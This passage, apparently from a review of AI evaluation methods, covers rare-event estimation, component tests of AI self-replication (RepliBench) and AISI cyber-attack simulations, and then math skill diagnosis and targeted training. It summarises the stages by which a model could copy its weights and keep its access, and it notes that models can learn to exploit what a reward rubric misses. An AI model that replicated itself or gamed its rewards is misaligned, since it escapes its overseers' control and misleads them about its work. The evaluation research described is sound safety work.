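The milestone method resembles techniques that engineers and physicists have used for decades to estimate rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one of them, adaptive multilevel splitting. A program generates many random cases, scores how close each is to the rare event, discards the lowest-scoring ones, and makes varied copies of the rest. It repeats this with rising thresholds and multiplies the shares that survived to estimate the event's probability. The program chooses the thresholds, so nobody has to list milestones, but it still needs a way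 to score closeness to the event.

Many dangerous outcomes, such as an agent deleting important data, either happen or don't, and have no obvious score of this kind. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a copy of the model so that the event becomes common, then corrects for the alteration. If the original model would write an output with probability p and the copy with probability q, an event in that output from the copy counts as p/q of an event. For example, if the event occurs in 10% of the copy's outputs, and each of those outputs is 100,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. The expert best-of-N method replaces p/q with 1/(i(i + 1)).

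They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. For the rarest events involving particular tokens in the output, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the model. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

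However, GPT-2 Small and the other model, a version of Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards, and the events involve short pieces of text. The correction multiplies together one ratio per token, so it can become very unstable over the long outputs that agents produce. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for long agent tasks.

### How evaluators use tests of components

Evaluators often test the components of a dangerous task without calculating a probability for the whole. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing itself on new computers, getting money or computing power, and keeping its access. AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but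 that passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

In the original results, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The risk this implies depends heavily on whether a model can retry each stage of a task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of four stages within ten attempts, which is about 6.7% per attempt. If it must pass all four in a row, its chance in one run is about one in 50,000. If it gets ten attempts at each stage and keeps its progress, its chance is one in 16.

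AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and worst at later ones, such as keeping their access. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, so these figures can't be used as success rates for the stages of a real attempt.

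*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that *RepliBench* never tests the abilities it covers in a single sequence. The paper's own test combines several of them. An agent must break into a computer, copy its own weights and supporting software there, and get the copy running.

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member AI companies use component tests in a similar way. In a "bottleneck assessment", a developer tests for an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. If the model can't supply it, the developer can conclude that the risk is low. Otherwise, the developer may add safeguards or run a "threat simulation", which tests a long stretch of the attack from end to end. The low-risk conclusion holds only if the experts are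 right that the ability is necessary, so an overlooked route would undermine it, as it would a milestone estimate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates success rates for the steps of an attack. Estimators are given the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model can solve consistently, and they judge how often attackers with access to that model would succeed at a particular step. These estimates depend on judgements about how the benchmark task relates to the step, whereas the milestone method measures attempts at the step itself.

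#### When whole-task successes become common enough to count

Component tests become less necessary as models improve. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Estimating the success rate directly from these attempts requires no assumptions about milestones. The estimate is rough, though, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

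Small improvements at each step can suddenly make success on a long task common. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the agent had one try at each, a 90% success rate per step would give a 3% chance of finishing. Raising the rate to 96% would give a 27% chance. An estimate that success is rare may therefore not hold for the next model, or even for a new version of the same one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

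Tests of individual stages are still useful when a model gets stuck early. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was weak at attacking the industrial systems, as AISI noted. Starting the model from a prepared state inside those systems would have tested this directly. The newer version completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

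Neither simulation includes active defenders or penalizes the model for actions that would set off an alarm. On a well-defended network, a failed attempt would be more likely to make the model lose its progress, because defenders might shut it out completely. Success rates there could be much lower, even if the model were just as good at every step.

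## Whether a diagnosis shows what to fix

Sub-skill scores may help a developer decide what to work on even if they are poor predictors of success on whole problems. If a diagnosis correctly identifies arithmetic as a model's weakness, work on arithmetic should improve the model's results on whole problems more than the same amount of work on something else. The comparison matters because almost any extra training, or a more careful prompt, can raise a score.

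The conjunctive model gives one reason to start with the weakest skill. Suppose a language model sets up 60% of problems correctly and gets the arithmetic right on 90%, independently, so it solves 54%. Raising set-up accuracy by ten points would increase that to 63%, but raising arithmetic accuracy by ten points would increase it only to 60%. In general, adding d to the success rate pᵢ of one skill adds Wd/pᵢ to the success rate W on whole problems, so the gain is largest where pᵢ is smallest.

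But the weakest skill may not be the best one to fix, because it may be harder to improve. If the effort that adds ten points to arithmetic adds only five to set-up, the model would solve 60% of problems after work on arithmetic and 58.5% after work on set-up.

### Prompts aimed at a weak skill

Hou and colleagues tried to improve four of the models they had tested on SMART, using prompts aimed at reasoning or arithmetic. The arithmetic prompt tells the model to solve the problem with its calculations written out, pick the calculation most likely to be wrong, redo it carefully and restate the answer. The reasoning prompt does the same for the step with the weakest justification. These are the models' final-answer accuracies, in percent:

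| Model | Original prompt | Targeted prompt | Change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.05 | 52.82 | +11.77 | Arithmetic |
| GLM4-32B | 54.13 | 56.28 | +2.15 | Arithmetic |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 77.55 | 78.15 | +0.60 | Reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.15 | 43.85 | −1.30 | Reasoning |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SMART can pinpoint a model's weakest skill and that working on that skill can improve the model's mathematics. They suggest that Llama got worse because it has little ability to reflect on its own work.

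The experiment didn't include a prompt aimed at a different skill or a general instruction to check the answer, so we can't tell whether Qwen improved because the prompt dealt with arithmetic. The arithmetic prompt also made Qwen write out its steps, which the original prompt may have discouraged. The reasoning prompt might have helped just as much for that reason. GLM4-32B had almost the same arithmetic score as Qwen and received the same prompt but gained only about two points, so a low arithmetic score was a poor guide to how much the prompt would help.

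All four models did worse on SMART's correction test than on the skill that Hou and colleagues targeted. Both prompts ask the model to find and repair a weak step in its own solution, so they rely on correction, the skill with the lowest SMART scores.

### Drilling skills separately

Training can change a skill more than a prompt can, but the model may not use the improved skill when solving a whole problem. Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laying the Foundation First?*, found an early example with LLaMA 2 7B. They trained the model in arithmetic, teaching it to split 12 × 43.5 into 12 × 40, 12 × 3 and 12 × 0.5. Its accuracy on such multiplications rose from 22.9% to 93.5%.

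They then tested it on GSM8K and on a harder version with longer numbers. They had also trained some versions of the model on word problems whose solutions used the drilled method. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | GSM8K | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems | 38.67 | 13.60 |
| Arithmetic drills mixed with ordinary word problems | 35.78 | 13.76 |
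| Word problems that use the drilled method | 41.77 | 24.66 |
| Drills first, then word problems that use the method | 48.36 | 28.06 |

The drills alone barely helped. In word problems, the model still wrote calculations such as 31 × 25 = 775 in a single step. But when it also learned to apply the method, doing the drills first added 6.6 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on the harder version. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern on the harder version. The full sequence involved more training than either part alone, which may explain some of its lead.

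Arithmetic was probably a real weakness here, but a developer who stopped after the drills would have concluded that it wasn't. A failed fix is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis, unless the developer checks that the model uses the new skill when it solves whole problems.

#### Two skills in one problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of skills, using separate problems for each skill, then tested it on problems that need both. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems to make them more likely in future. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined task was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

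Training greatly improved some of the separate skills. For example, accuracy on rotating-polygon problems rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But most of the combined tasks improved by only a few points, and the polynomial task didn't improve at all. The two drills may not cover everything that task requires. The answer to the example polynomial problem is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of each polynomial wouldn't be enough to get it.

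Sun and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the SMART trial lacks. They took the pairs of skills with the largest gains on combined problems, 7.5 and 15 points, and repeated the training with one or both skills replaced by related ones. Replacing one skill made the gain much smaller, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. So the benefit seems to have come from those particular skills rather than from extra practice at mathematics. However, the largest gains in any experiment are partly luck, so they would probably shrink somewhat in a repeat even with the original skills.

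The same paper also proposes a specific remedy based on a diagnosis, but nobody tested it. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix. As the problems got harder, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the share spent guessing at the answer rose. The calculations it did became more accurate. They therefore suggest encouraging models to do the calculations, rather than trying to improve their arithmetic. Training one copy of a model each way would test this.

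#### Repairing a failed combination

A developer could also train directly on the combinations that fail. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tests this on its soft prompts, which are blocks of learned inputs. These blocks mostly worked alone but failed together in a single call. The researchers repaired a pair by retraining one of the two blocks on examples of the combined task.

Editing a skill with eight examples per pair often damaged that skill. Its median accuracy when used alone fell to between 0.9% and 23%, depending on the model and the block. Also rehearsing the skill's original task kept the median between about 89% and 99%, but required twice as many examples. With up to 1,024 combined examples per pair, rehearsal repaired nearly every pair in three small models with little harm to either skill.

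The repairs hardly helped when the repaired skill was combined with a new one. In one set of skills for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers retrained the second skill in a sequence on 256 examples with each of several first skills, leaving one first skill out. Average accuracy was 90.4% on the combinations used in training and 10.4% on combinations with the left-out skill, compared with 5.7% before any repair. Accuracy improved by ten points or more in only 4 of the 27 tests with a new combination.

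The repair seems to have taught the model to combine the second skill with particular other skills. If the fault had been a general inability to combine that skill with others, the repair should have carried over. Only this set of skills was tested for transfer, so the result may not hold for other skills or for ordinary training.

### Rewarding sound steps

Mang and colleagues diagnosed a different problem: a model trained only to reach right answers learns to reach some of them by unsound steps (false positives). They changed the reward to discourage the types of false positive they had found.

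1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem, with criteria aimed at those errors. A rubric might require a solution to show that a divisor isn't zero, or to state how each step leads to the next.
2. Gemini marked sample solutions against the rubrics.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict Gemini's marks.
4. A second model of the same size practised on about 9,000 problems, with the first model's predicted mark as its reward.

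For comparison, a third model was trained on the same problems with the same settings, but its reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the answer-only model produced at least one solution that Gemini accepted as sound on 26.7% of the problems (8 of 30), while the rubric-trained model did so on 62.6% (about 19). Training with the rubric also raised the share of problems with at least one correct final answer from 57.9% to 83.9%. Mang and colleagues found similar trends on three other benchmarks and with an 8-billion-parameter model.

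The kinds of false positive changed too:

| Type of error | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, and the only errors in the table that increased were those that don't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer solutions, which have more places for slips to occur. However, the counts leave out flawed solutions that got full marks under the rubric. A model trained on rubrics may learn to make the errors that rubrics miss, so the real improvement could be smaller.

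A comparison with human graders suggests that Gemini didn't favour the rubric-trained model when judging the results, which was a risk because Gemini had also written the rubrics and marked the training examples. The human graders judged 153 of that model's solutions unsound, and Gemini caught 152 of them. For the answer-only model, it caught 144 of 152.

Rubric rewards clearly worked better than answer-only rewards in this experiment, but the diagnosis may not be the reason. The rubric gives partial credit, which provides more guidance than a reward of 0 or 1. It also passes on a much stronger model's judgement, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of the rubrics. Scoring every step with Gemini without rubrics would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one. A test of the diagnosis itself would compare these rubrics with ones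 that Gemini wrote without knowing about the six types of error.

### Choosing training data

A developer with a limited training budget could use a diagnosis to choose which problems to train on. This was a new use for the statistical methods behind the Q-matrix in early 2025. *CDS* (2025), which uses these methods in writing training problems, calls the approach highly underexplored.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler diagnosis. A language model describes the ability that each benchmark question tests, and a program groups similar descriptions into a tree, from broad abilities to narrow ones. The program looks for branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on using trigonometry in geometry.

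Zeng and colleagues generated training problems for the weaknesses they found. Training on these problems raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on problems generated for a generic ability such as "mathematical reasoning". Some of the difference may come from how specific the requests were, because a request for problems on a narrow topic may produce better or more varied problems than a vague request, even if the model is already good at that topic. Generating problems for equally narrow strengths would control for this.

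*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) compared more alternatives, using small models that had stopped improving on ordinary MATH training data. A reward model picked out the questions where a model's solution looked weak. GPT-4o-mini then read those solutions and listed the skills they lacked, and how often each skill was missing determined how much training data it received. One version used existing questions that need those skills, and the other used new questions written by GPT-4o-mini.

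They built four other training sets, also with about 9,500 examples each. GPT-4o-mini helped write the solutions in all six sets, so a stronger teacher can't explain the differences. The table shows accuracy on MATH and the average of nine test scores, in percent.

| Training set | Llama 3.2 3B: MATH | Llama 3.2 3B: average | Qwen2.5 3B: MATH | Qwen2.5 3B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.0 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 39.4 |
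| All MATH questions | 45.2 | 31.7 | 56.6 | 39.9 |
| Hard questions only | 45.6 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 40.1 |
| Questions worded like the weak ones | 46.0 | 32.8 | 57.5 | 41.6 |
| New questions based on those | 48.8 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Questions needing the missing skills | 51.5 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 |
| New questions needing the missing skills | 50.2 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 44.6 |

Both skill-based sets beat every alternative for both models. Llama gained 7.5 points on MATH from questions chosen by skill, but only 1.2 from the untargeted control, the set with all the MATH questions. The sets based on wording show that choosing problems that look like the failed ones isn't enough. The missing skills were often basic, such as simple algebra, and a question that needs the same algebra can look quite different.

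The averages somewhat overstate the advantage. Two of the nine scores come from AIME contests with 30 problems each, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to a contest's score. Without those two scores, the lead of the best skill-based set over the best alternative shrinks from 3.9 to 2.6 points for Llama and from 3.0 to 1.9 for Qwen. When He and colleagues followed each kind of training with reinforcement learning, the lead on MATH was only 1.8 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen.

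The diagnosis by He and colleagues has come closest to passing the test, because training on the weaknesses they identified helped more than the same amount of training on other problems. They still needed one more control to show that each model's particular profile of weaknesses mattered. If the small models all lack the same basic skills, a single list of those skills might work for every model without individual diagnosis. Training Llama on problems chosen for Qwen's weaknesses, and Qwen on problems chosen for Llama's, would show how much individual diagnosis adds.
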